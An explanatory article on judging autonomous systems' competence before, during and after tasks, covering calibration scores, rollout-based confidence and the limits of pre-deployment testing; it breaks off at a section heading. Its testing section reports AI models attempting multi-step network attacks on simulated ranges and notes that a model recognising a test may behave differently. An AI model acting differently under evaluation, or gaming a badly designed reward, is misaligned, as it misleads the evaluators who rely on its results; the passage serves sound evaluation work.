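# Assessing machine competence before, during and after a task: what each timing can show

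## What does it mean to assess competence before, during or after a task?

Competence assessment means judging how well an autonomous system can do a given job. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a mobile robot, a driverless car or a software agent built on a language model. People, or the system itself, can make the judgement before the work starts, while it goes on, or after it has ended. For example, a small wheeled robot that carries parcels across a warehouse might have to reach a marked goal within 60 seconds. The warehouse manager might ask at the start whether the robot will get there in time, halfway along whether it still will, and at the end whether it did. These questions call for different evidence, and the manager uses the answers for different purposes.

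The 60-second limit is the *standard*, the threshold a person sets for an outcome to count as good enough. If the customer can wait 90 seconds, the robot becomes more competent at the job, even though neither it nor the floor has changed. Conditions on the floor matter too, since a robot that crosses an empty aisle in 45 seconds may take two minutes when the aisle is full of people. So *competence* is how far a system can reach stated outcomes, to a stated standard, in stated conditions, and a claim of competence that leaves one of these out is hard to check. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines proficiency in nearly the same way, using the probability and extent of success, a time limit, a range of variation in the environment, and standards that fit the context. Other work uses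 "competency" to mean much the same as "proficiency".

Performance is what happened on a particular run, and it is only evidence about competence. The robot may arrive in 50 seconds because nobody happened to be in the aisle. Norton and colleagues point out that if it does badly after a confident forecast, the cause may be a lack of proficiency or circumstances outside its control. Some tasks cannot be done at all. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, describe a software agent ordered to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. However skilled the agent is, the right response is to report that the job is impossible. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, insist on looking at how an agent gets its results as well as the results themselves. A robot that clips two shelves on the way may still meet the time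 limit, but it would fail any sensible standard for collisions.

A *competence report* is a statement of how competent a system is, was or will be at a task. It may be a probability, a set of measurements that track proficiency, or an explanation of why the system can or cannot do the task. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), an announcement from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, describes two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car's report gives 90 percent accuracy at telling people from objects and more than 1,000 completed runs, while the other's gives 99 percent accuracy and fewer than 100 runs. A rider needs both figures because the higher accuracy is based on far fewer runs.

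An assessment is a *self-assessment* if the system produces the report about itself, and an *external assessment* if a manager, a test engineer or a separate program does. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a language model judge another copy's chances of fixing a software bug. The two copies could have different instructions and see different things, so this is self-assessment only in a loose sense.

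### The evidence at each moment

Kaddour and colleagues have a compact way to write down what changes between the timings. The quantity of interest is

P(the agent succeeds at task *t* | *I*),

the probability of success given *I*, the information available when someone asks. The agent and the task stay fixed, and *I* changes.

For *a priori* assessment, made before the task begins, *I* contains the task and a model of how things usually go. Say the warehouse route is 30 metres long and the robot cruises at 0.75 metres per second, so an undisturbed run takes 40 seconds. The robot's software can simulate the trip 100 times, with people wandering into the aisle. If 82 of those runs finish within the time limit, it reports 82 percent. That figure reflects today's floor only as far as the map and the model already describe it.

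*In situ* assessment takes place during the task, so it can also use evidence from the part already completed. Suppose a pallet blocked the aisle and the robot has covered only 12 metres after 30 seconds. The remaining 18 metres take 24 seconds at cruising speed, so the robot should arrive at 54 seconds, six seconds inside the limit. This estimate is better informed than the 82 percent in one respect, because the robot has already encountered the first pallet. It still relies on the same model as before to predict the rest of the trip.

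*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of software agents on simulated household chores, separates three judgements an agent can make in the middle of a task: which of the task's requirements it has met so far, whether its last action helped or did harm, and which requirements it will have met at the end. In the paper's example of putting a key on a table, picking up the key is progress and dropping it on the way is regression. An agent can be right about one of these judgements and wrong about another. The robot might correctly place itself at the 12-metre mark and still misjudge whether it can make up the time.

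*Post hoc* assessment comes after the task has ended. It can draw on the whole run and perhaps the outcome, but the outcome is not always known. The robot stops at 57 seconds, and its log records a delivery. If its estimate of its own position has drifted by a metre, the parcel is beside the goal and the log is wrong. A person who measured the parcel's distance from the goal would have information that the robot lacks. Coding agents often lack information about the outcome too. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the agent that reviewed the finished work had the task description, the proposed change and the altered code, but it could not see the results of the tests that decided whether the change was correct. In such cases the reviewer still has to predict whether the task succeeded, even though the outcome is already fixed.

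Assessing a machine's competence before a task helps people decide whether to delegate it. Assessing it during the task helps them decide whether to intervene, and assessing it afterwards helps them decide whether to accept the result and what to learn from it. Israelsen and colleagues give the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts through a road network where a motorcycle gang is trying to steal them. A dispatcher can assess the truck's competence before it leaves to decide whether to send it or wait. News of a closed road is a reason to assess it again on the way. An assessment after the delivery can help determine whether the truck needs better software or hardware. With coding agents, a trustworthy score at the end would let a company accept high-scoring work automatically and send the rest to human reviewers.

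The consequences of a wrong report also depend on its timing, because a correct warning can prevent less as the run goes on. Before departure, it can prevent the entire failed run. At second 50, it saves ten seconds of driving and may prevent a collision. Once the robot has stopped, a warning can't save the run, but it can still keep the manager from shipping a parcel that never reached the goal.

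### Two clocks

Writers on competence use "before", "during" and "after" relative to either a single task or the whole deployment of a system. For the warehouse robot, a task lasts about a minute, while the deployment runs from the robot's first day in service to its last. Suppose an engineer reviews delivery 41 after the robot completes it. The review is post hoc relative to the task, but in situ relative to the deployment, because the robot is still in service. If the engineer uses the review to decide whether delivery 42 should go ahead, it also becomes part of an a priori assessment of that next task.

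Confusing timing within a single task with timing across a series of tasks can make sound statements look contradictory. Norton and colleagues write that performance metrics belong mainly to in situ and post hoc assessment. That must be right for a single task, since a robot that has not started the task has no performance to measure. They also allow a robot to use its past performance on similar tasks as an a priori assessment. Both statements hold because the past performance comes from tasks the robot did before the one being assessed.

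In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) gave a small humanoid robot software that keeps a success probability for each action, such as 0.9 for a short dance. The software updates this probability every time the robot completes the action, and the updated value after one dance serves as the robot's forecast for the next.

Past runs are a guide to the next run only if the next run resembles them, and a person or some part of the system has to judge whether it does. A record of 5,000 deliveries on an empty night shift is weak evidence of how a robot will perform on a crowded afternoon. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the record describes the robot as it was before the update. Tests before deployment work the same way. An engineer scores each test drive of a driverless car after it ends, so the score is a post hoc assessment of that drive, but the scores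 together are a priori evidence about a service that has not yet opened.

### Where the division came from

The three-way split goes back to a funding call, the Office of Naval Research's *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative*, with proposals from US universities due by November 2017. The last of its 24 topics was the self-assessment of proficiency. The Navy's research managers wanted methods that would work before a task (a priori), with only estimates of the environment and context; during it (in situ); and afterwards ("ex post"), with knowledge of the completed task. They complained that engineers had ways for machines to diagnose known faults, but little for detecting when a machine with no faults was operating beyond its experience. They wanted only to measure proficiency, and excluded adaptation to improve it.

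A team from Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, Tufts and the University of Massachusetts Lowell won a five-year, $7.5 million award, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous systems need to predict, monitor, judge their own performance* (2018). The work by Frasca and colleagues came out of the Tufts group. They call the last stage "a posteriori" and, in a footnote, credit the division into stages to the Navy's call. Norton and colleagues, who come from all four universities, call the same stage "post hoc".

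DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, announced in January 2019 and since completed, emphasised assessment before and during a task. Avionics International (2020) described its use for choosing the right system for a task beforehand and for alerting the operator in real time when a task moves outside the system's competence. Israelsen and colleagues later related the three timings to a scheme that computes a machine's "self-confidence" from five factors. They developed it mostly for use before a task, but argue that the same calculations could in principle run during or after one, with records of real execution replacing much of the simulated data.

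By 2026 researchers had extended the division beyond physical robots. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to coding agents, asking whether agents can predict failure before anyone commits resources, recognise it as it unfolds, and verify their own finished work. Yang and colleagues took the framework from the Tufts paper and applied it to agents in simulated homes.

### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose the robot reports a 0.8 probability of success before a run, and the run fails. The report may still have been good, because a run with an 80 percent chance of success fails one time in five. We need a set of forecasts to judge how good the reports are. The table below shows ten invented deliveries, six of which met the 60-second standard, and the probability of success that each of three forecasters gave before every run.

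| Delivery | Within 60 seconds? | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 4 | yes | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 6 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 7 | yes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 8 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 9 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 10 | no | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
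| **ECE** (0 is perfect) | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| **AUROC** (1 is perfect) | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **Brier score** (0 is perfect) | | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A common measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one groups the forecasts by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of runs that succeeded, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Forecaster A said 0.8 for five runs, of which four succeeded, and 0.4 for another five, of which two succeeded. Both gaps are zero, so A's ECE is zero. Forecaster C said 0.95 for six runs that all succeeded, a gap of 0.05, and 0.85 for four runs that all failed, a gap of 0.85. C's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

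*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet on one success and one failure drawn at random. AUROC is how often the success has the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Forecaster A gives the success a higher forecast in 12 pairs, an equal one in 10 and a lower one in 2, so its AUROC is 17 out of 24, or 0.71. Forecaster C gives the success a higher forecast in all 24, so its AUROC is 1.

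The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. Forecaster B is off by 0.4 on each of the six successes and by 0.6 on each of the four failures, so its score is (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Researchers often classify the Brier score as a calibration measure, as Chen and colleagues do, but it also depends on discrimination, which is why A has a better Brier score than B even though both have a perfect ECE.

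Forecaster B always gives 0.6, which is the *base rate*, the share of all runs that succeed. B's forecasts are therefore perfectly calibrated, but they don't help tell one run from another. All 24 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the level of chance. Suppose the manager can have a person carry some of the parcels. B's forecasts give no reason to pick one delivery over another, whereas with A's the manager would give the robot the first five deliveries, of which four arrive on time, and the person the rest.

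ECE alone does not detect this. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always states the base rate gets the same perfect ECE as an oracle who is certain and right every time. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) adds that, under every known measure of calibration error, a forecaster with real information about each case can do at least as well by discarding it and stating the average. Rewarding calibration alone therefore rewards forecasters for falling back on the base rate. Calibration error also does not account for the stakes. If the parcels are fragile and the manager wants a 90 percent chance of success before sending the robot, A's forecasts never justify a run, even though A's ECE is zero.

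Forecaster C has the opposite problem, which is easier to fix. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a manager with a record of past outcomes could learn to read C's 0.95 as "will succeed" and C's 0.85 as "will fail", and would then have a perfect forecaster. Relabelling B's forecasts would not help, because they have no order.

The correction requires a record of past runs, and ten runs are too few for a reliable one. Even if A's probabilities were exactly right and the runs were independent, only about one in seven sets of ten runs would match those probabilities exactly, as the table does with four successes in five and two in five. The other sets would show some calibration error by chance alone.

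## What can a machine predict about itself before it starts?

An engineer can correct a robot's forecasts against a record of past runs, but a new job has no such record. The robot may still have a *world model*, an internal simulation of itself and its surroundings, in which it can run the job many times before it moves. Each simulated run is a *rollout*. The robot's software compares the outcomes of the rollouts with the standard, then turns the comparison into a confidence score and the score into words.

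Designers can write a world model by hand, from a map and some rules of motion. Where the physics is too complicated for that, a neural network can learn the model from recorded runs. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, trained such a network on runs in which the robot took random actions, so that the model would not be tied to one task or one way of choosing actions. A forecast begins from the real starting state. The robot's planner picks an action, the network randomly draws a plausible next state, and these two steps repeat until the task ends. Because the draws are random, repeating the forecast gives a range of possible runs. The network receives no real observations after the starting state, so an early prediction error can affect every later step.

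Israelsen and colleagues think it is impractical, for complex tasks, to list the assumptions behind the robot's design and check each one before departure, because the list would be enormous and designers can't know in advance which assumptions will matter. Rollouts instead show the combined consequences of all the assumptions, without testing whether they are true.

### Turning rollouts into a score

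Suppose the warehouse robot, which has 60 seconds to deliver its parcel, runs ten rollouts and gets times of 45, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55, 57, 58, 63 and 68 seconds. Eight of the ten are within the limit, so the robot could report 80 percent. Israelsen and colleagues prefer a score that also reflects how far each time is from the limit. The score comes from finance, where analysts weigh an investment's likely gains above a target against its likely shortfalls.

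Let *z* be the outcome of a rollout, measured so that higher is better, and let *z\** be the standard. The *upper partial moment*, or UPM, is the average amount by which the rollouts beat the standard, with a zero for every rollout that misses it. The *lower partial moment*, or LPM, is the average shortfall, with a zero for every rollout that meets it:

UPM = average of max(*z* − *z\**, 0)

LPM = average of max(*z\** − *z*, 0)

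score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

Neither average can be negative, so the score lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if no rollout falls short of the standard and −1 if none beats it. If every rollout exactly meets the standard, both averages are zero and the score is undefined.

In the warehouse, the margin is the number of seconds to spare. The eight punctual runs have margins of 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 seconds, a total of 61. The two late runs are 3 and 8 seconds over, a total of 11. We can use totals instead of averages because dividing both by the ten runs would not change the score, which is (61 − 11) / (61 + 11), or 0.69. Some studies, including *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), put confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. To convert the score to that scale, we add 1 and halve the result. This gives UPM / (UPM + LPM), which here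 is 61/72, or 0.85.

The 0.85 depends on how far each run falls from the standard, so it isn't an 85 percent chance of success. If the slowest rollout took 168 seconds instead of 68, the confidence would drop to 61/172, or 0.35, even though eight runs in ten would still be on time. Someone who wants a probability can count the runs on each side of the standard and ignore the margins. Israelsen and colleagues treat this count as a special case of the same ratio, and on the 0-to-1 scale it gives 80 percent. The Brier score can then test such forecasts against real outcomes.

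Combining the margins into one number loses some of the information they add. A robot that beats the limit by one second in nine rollouts out of ten and misses it by three seconds in the tenth scores (9 − 3) / (9 + 3), or 0.5. A robot that misses the limit by one second in nine rollouts and beats it by 27 seconds in the tenth gets the same score, (27 − 9) / (27 + 9), even though it is usually late. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest squaring the margins, using separate thresholds for gains and losses, or computing the score for a range of standards. The last remedy seems the most useful, because the score can change abruptly near a threshold. A robot that takes 59 seconds in every rollout scores a perfect 1, but it would score −1 if every rollout took two seconds longer.

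### Turning the score into words

An operator may not know how to interpret a score of 0.69, so researchers usually translate it into a label. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) labels scores from 0.25 to 0.75 "good" and anything higher "very good". *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) starts "very good" at 0.5. The warehouse robot's score, from the same ten rollouts, would therefore be "good" on the first scale and "very good" on the second, so users have to learn the scale to understand the label.

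The 2022 study also prints a formula that does not have the range it is supposed to have. A simulated robot crossed a grid of craters and debris, and its software ran 100 simulations before each task. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost one for every move. The researchers set the standard at a total of zero points. Their formula takes the part of the average reward that comes from runs above the standard, divides it by the part that comes from runs below it, and puts the resulting ratio *R* into

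score = 2 / (1 + e^*R*) − 1.

With a threshold of zero, the top of the ratio is never negative and the bottom is never positive. *R* is therefore zero or less, e^*R* is at most 1, and the score can't go below zero. A robot that fell into a crater in all 100 simulations would score exactly 0, which the study's own table translates as "fair". Making the bottom of the ratio positive doesn't repair the formula, because the score could then never rise above zero. What is missing is a logarithm. Israelsen and colleagues use

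score = 2 / (1 + e^(−log(UPM/LPM))) − 1,

which simplifies to the formula given earlier and runs from −1 to 1 as it should. The mistake may be confined to the printed page, since the 2022 study lists two labels for negative scores and describes them as reports the robot could make.

### Five factors, two of them worked out

A score may be low because the task is hard, the robot plans badly, or its model is wrong. Israelsen and colleagues' scheme, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, has five factors meant to separate these causes.

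| Factor | Question | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Do the expected results meet the standard? | Worked out in detail and used in several studies |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task? | Worked out in detail for the doughnut truck |
| Model quality | Does the world model match the world? | Partial versions, used during tasks |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the machine's goals match what the user wants? | Ideas only |
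| Past experience | What do earlier runs suggest, including those of other machines? | Ideas only |

The outcome factor, the score described above, mostly reflects the difficulty of the roads in the doughnut-truck example. The researchers simulated 1,000 runs on each of three road networks. On a network where the motorcycle gang could always intercept the truck, the score indicated no chance of success. It was higher on networks with more escape routes and more ways to reach the goal. The truck had the best possible plan for each network, so a low score here does not mean the software planned badly.

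To measure solver quality, the researchers simulate the truck's planner and a *trusted solver*, a slower planner with more computing time or memory, and measure how far apart their distributions of total reward are. A score of 1 means that the planners do equally well, 0 that the truck's planner is much worse, and 2 that it is much better. (The printed formula has the wrong sign and would favour the worse planner, but the worked examples are correct.) Running the trusted solver before every delivery would cancel the time saved by using a fast planner, so the researchers ran it on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict how well it would do on a new road network.

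Their experiments show why a planner needs a fresh check for each task. On a network of 13 intersections, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked nine ahead. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it. Those that looked seven or ten ahead fell far short. Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, higher than those that looked four to 19 ahead. The researchers tentatively suggest that some foresight makes the truck wait to avoid the gang, and it loses points while waiting.

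The other factors are harder to assess because they concern how people turned the job into a mathematical problem. An evaluator can assess model quality by calculating how likely the machine's recorded experiences would be if its model were true. This requires records, which a truck about to make its first delivery on a new road network doesn't have. For alignment with the user's intent, existing methods can help test whether the machine ranks outcomes as the user would, but Israelsen and colleagues know of no method that tests whether the machine's description of the task includes everything the user cares about. Past experience could add facts that no designer put into the model. For instance, if fuel became expensive, the gang might stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush, and a truck could learn this from another company's deliveries.

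### Why the outcome score depends on the other factors

Israelsen and colleagues took the road network with the most escape routes, where the truck had scored well, and stopped the planner before it had settled on a good plan. Every simulated run then ended below the standard, giving an outcome score of −1. The forecast was correct, since the truck would have done badly with that plan. But a dispatcher who saw only the −1 would probably blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the truck just needed more time to plan. The dispatcher also needs the solver score to tell whether the problem is the roads or the unfinished plan. The solver score can be interpreted without the outcome score, because a poor outcome score gives no reason to doubt it.

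A bad world model is more dangerous than a bad plan, because it can make the outcome score too high. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, studied a simulated robot arm that had to get a ball to a target within 30 seconds. They trained several copies of the world model and compared their predictions. The task itself is unpredictable if the copies all predict the same wide range of outcomes, whereas differences between their predictions mean that they lack relevant data. The researchers measured these differences in bits.

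| Condition | Disagreement between copies (bits) | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Random noise in the arm's movements | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the range of the training data | 0.690 | 84.3% |

The models disagreed most in the unfamiliar states, yet the forecast there was nine points higher than in the noisy but familiar condition. Acharya and colleagues give no actual success rates, so the forecast of 84.3 percent may have been right. But an operator who sees only that figure can't tell that the model was extrapolating. Reporting the disagreement next to the forecast would reveal this. It would not reveal an error that all the models share, such as one caused by an object missing from the data they were all trained on.

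### A simulated aircraft in two winds

The 2025 aircraft study applied the outcome factor to a machine that had learned its own world model. The machine was a simulated fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of 2.6 metres, and it had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could. The researchers trained the world model on 40,000 one-minute flights in which the drone moved its controls at random. During a mission, the drone used the model once a second to compare possible sequences of control movements and carried out the first step of the best one.

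Earlier versions of the outcome factor scored the total reward, as in the crater study. This is awkward for operators, who would have to know how many points the designers gave for a target or a unit of battery charge to set a sensible threshold. In *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022) had tried both the reward-based score and one based on outcomes people can name. The later study used only the named outcomes: battery charge left at the end, time to the first target, and number of targets visited. Because these outcomes come in whole steps, the formula counts a run that exactly meets the standard as one step above it. Otherwise a drone asked to visit three targets would get no credit for visiting exactly three.

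The software simulated the mission 25 times in calm air and 25 times in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The table gives the average outcomes, with standard deviations in brackets, and the reports that Conlon and colleagues derive from them.

| | Calm air | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |
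| "At least 40% of the battery left?" | very good | very bad |
| "First target within 20 seconds?" | very good | very good |
| "At least three targets?" | very good | even chance |
| "At least four targets?" | very bad | very bad |

The averages alone show only part of the risk. In the wind, the drone reached its first target slightly sooner on average, but the times varied twice as much, and in some runs it got there only in the last few seconds. It averaged 2.5 targets, not far below 3, but individual runs ranged from none to four. The scores reflect this spread because they use the whole distribution.

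The labels are less convincing. The study describes "very good" as high certainty of success and "very bad" as high certainty of failure. If the battery levels followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, with an average of 52 percent and a standard deviation of 23, about three in ten calm missions would finish below the 40 percent mark. In the wind, nearly three in ten would finish above it. An operator who took the labels literally would be much too sure in both cases. A sample of 25 runs also gives little information about rare events. If 5 percent of missions ended in a crash, more than a quarter of such samples would contain no crashes.

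Simulating a set of rollouts took about 47 seconds on a laptop, and analysing them took less than a thousandth of a second. That wait is acceptable before take-off, but it would be a problem for a fixed-wing aircraft that had to reassess itself in flight, because it can't stop in the air while its software runs more simulations.

### The gap between simulation and reality

The aircraft study shows that the scores move in the right direction when the wind strengthens, but the researchers did not check the scores' accuracy against a separate set of flights, real or simulated. They leave tests on real aircraft to future work. A real drone would also meet conditions that the simulation left out. The simulated wind had the same speed and direction everywhere and never changed during a mission, so a world model trained in that simulator can't learn about gusts. The simulated battery drained in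 simple proportion to thrust.

The same problem can arise in the warehouse. Suppose someone has left a pallet in the aisle since the robot last updated its map, and going round it adds 10 seconds to every run. The ten times become 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 65, 67, 68, 73 and 78 seconds. The margins within the limit now total 7 and the margins beyond it total 57, so the confidence should be 7/64, or 0.11. The robot will still report 0.85, because the pallet isn't in its model. Even ten thousand rollouts would only give a more precise estimate of how the robot would do in an aisle without a pallet.

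Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tested how such an omission affects a robot's choices. A simulated robot had to choose one of three delivery points in an area with craters and patches of dust, and it picked the one with the highest forecast confidence. When the obstacles stayed where the map showed them, this produced significantly more deliveries than a random choice. When the researchers moved the obstacles shortly after the start without updating the robot's map, the forecast had no significant advantage over a random choice, although a version that reassessed itself on the way did better than both. The robot's model of its own movements was exact throughout, so the outdated map alone was enough to make the forecast nearly useless for choosing a destination.

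Israelsen and colleagues recognize the problem and offer two partial replies. First, people set the standards from outside, so a machine can't look more competent by lowering them. Second, an operator can check the factors against one another, since low confidence in the model or the solver is a reason to doubt a high outcome score. The researchers call this "limited protection", because most of the data behind the factors still comes from the machine's own version of the task.

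The pallet shows one limit of an external standard. The standard stays at 60 seconds, but the forecast is wrong. The solver check misses the error because the trusted solver would plan its route on the same outdated map. A check on the model could catch it, but only with observations from the aisle, which the robot doesn't have before it sets off. An external standard can also fail if the evaluators define it in terms of reward. A machine with a badly designed reward function may then collect plenty of reward, and score highly, without doing what anyone wanted.

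The framework also assumes the machine's perception is accurate, so a robot with a faulty camera could pass every check on its decisions. It needs forecasts of complete runs, which are hard to get from a machine that has learned what to do without learning a model of its surroundings. Israelsen and colleagues conclude that such a machine can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

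They therefore also want evidence from outside the machine's self-assessment. DARPA's programme on competency-aware machine learning asked its research teams for measures of four things: whether an assessment includes every factor that affects competence, whether it gets each factor's effect right, whether its predictions are accurate, and whether the machine keeps performing at the level it has stated. A pallet missing from the machine's model is a failure of the first kind. A single trip down the aisle would reveal the omission, which more simulation with the same model can't do.

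## What can testing before deployment establish?

A trip down the real aisle tests the robot itself, unlike a simulated trip. Before deployment, the developer, the buyer or an outside laboratory can give a system a set of such tasks and use its scores to judge how it will do in service. How well the scores support that judgement depends on the number of runs and how closely they resemble the work to come.

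### What a clean record supports

Suppose the warehouse robot makes 300 test deliveries and every one meets the 60-second standard. It may still fail sometimes. Let *p* be the true probability that a delivery fails. If the deliveries are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A robot that fails 0.5 percent of the time would get through 300 deliveries without a failure in about 22 percent of such tests, so a clean record doesn't rule out that failure rate. A robot that fails 2 percent of the time would manage it in only about 0.2 percent of them. To draw a line between plausible and implausible rates, testers usually look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have a 5 percent chance:

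(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs this gives *p* = 0.0099. A run of tests with no failures would be even less likely at any higher failure rate, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the robot fails less than about 1 percent of the time. When *p* is small, 3/*n* is a good approximation of it, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
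|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To lower the upper limit on the failure rate tenfold, testers need about ten times as many runs. This is practical for late parcels but very difficult for rare disasters such as fatal car crashes.

The 95 percent means that a robot that fails at least 1 percent of the time would pass no more than about 5 percent of such tests. The chance that a robot that has passed is better than that also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent. If a buyer tests 100 designs that each fail 1 percent of the time, about five will pass without a failure, and a buyer who looks only at those five will overestimate their reliability.

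If one delivery in 300 is late, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 percent, and the testers would need 473 runs with no more than one failure to bring it back to 1 percent. They can't drop the bad run from the count. If they repair the fault, they have to start counting again, because the repaired robot is a different robot from the one they tested.

### When the bound does not hold

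The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the test conditions match those of actual use, and that the system stays the same, but all three assumptions often fail.

Suppose the testers made their 300 deliveries over ten days, 30 a day, and the robot's main weakness is a wet floor. A floor that is dry in the morning probably stays dry until evening, so each day's deliveries tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, each day counts as one trial, so the whole test has only ten trials and the upper limit is 26 percent. Testers of software agents can make the same mistake by running a handful of tasks many times, because they learn mostly about those tasks and little about how the agent will do on a new one.

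Unrepresentative conditions are harder to correct for. Suppose the robot never fails in an empty aisle but is late on one run in twenty when the aisle is crowded. If the testers work at night, when the aisle is empty, all 300 runs will succeed. If 40 percent of real deliveries go through a crowd, the robot will be late on 2 percent overall, twice the 1 percent limit inferred from the tests. More night runs would only make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. After 3,000, they would infer a limit of 0.1 percent.

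Tests of AI agents can differ from real use in their surroundings and in what counts as good enough. Developers commonly compare coding agents on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, for example, consists of real problems from public software projects and scores a proposed repair by running automatic tests. According to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), project maintainers rejected half of the repairs that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions.

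Security tests have a similar gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The institute noted that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts, all of which a well-protected company would have. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it would at work, which makes the result harder to apply to real use.

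The third assumption fails whenever someone updates the system. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step AISI range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later version of the same model finished in six of ten, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. That difference alone doesn't prove an improvement, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much in about a quarter of such comparisons. But the later version also passed a second range in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A buyer who relied on the first results would have underestimated the later version, which had the same product name.

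### Why a success shows more than a failure

The 300 deliveries tested reliability, or how often the robot completes a job that evaluators already know it can do. Evaluators also test capability, or whether a system can do something at all. They often do this for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is enough to show that it can complete that attack in those conditions. Even one success would have been enough, provided that the scoring was sound and the model had not memorised the answer. The same success rate would be too low for a warehouse robot delivering parcels, because a warehouse needs deliveries to be reliable.

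The seven unfinished attempts are much weaker evidence of inability. A model may fail because the task is beyond it, or because the testers gave it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. The effect of a limit on the length of a run is the easiest to see. Testers often set this limit in *tokens*, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI plots the number of steps each model completed against the tokens it used, up to 100 million. If the testers had stopped every run at 10 million, some models might have looked less able.

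Test results also depend on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a language model act as an agent by giving it instructions and tools and passing the results back. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) analysed published results on coding benchmarks and found that they could predict an agent's success well by adding one number for the model's ability to another for the scaffold's. A low score can therefore come from a weak scaffold around a strong model, and someone with a better scaffold may later get the model to do tasks it failed in testing.

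A model can also fail every attempt by chance, which is a further reason for caution. The formula for clean records can be applied to failures instead of successes, and it shows that a model that fails all of 12 attempts may still succeed in up to 22 percent of attempts under the same conditions. A success rate that high would be useful to an attacker who can try many times.

Partial results help distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Across its ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. On a pass-or-fail score, Opus 4.6 would look no better than a model that completed no steps. But since it got halfway on average, its failure to finish was weak evidence that such attacks were out of reach.

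### How quickly results go out of date

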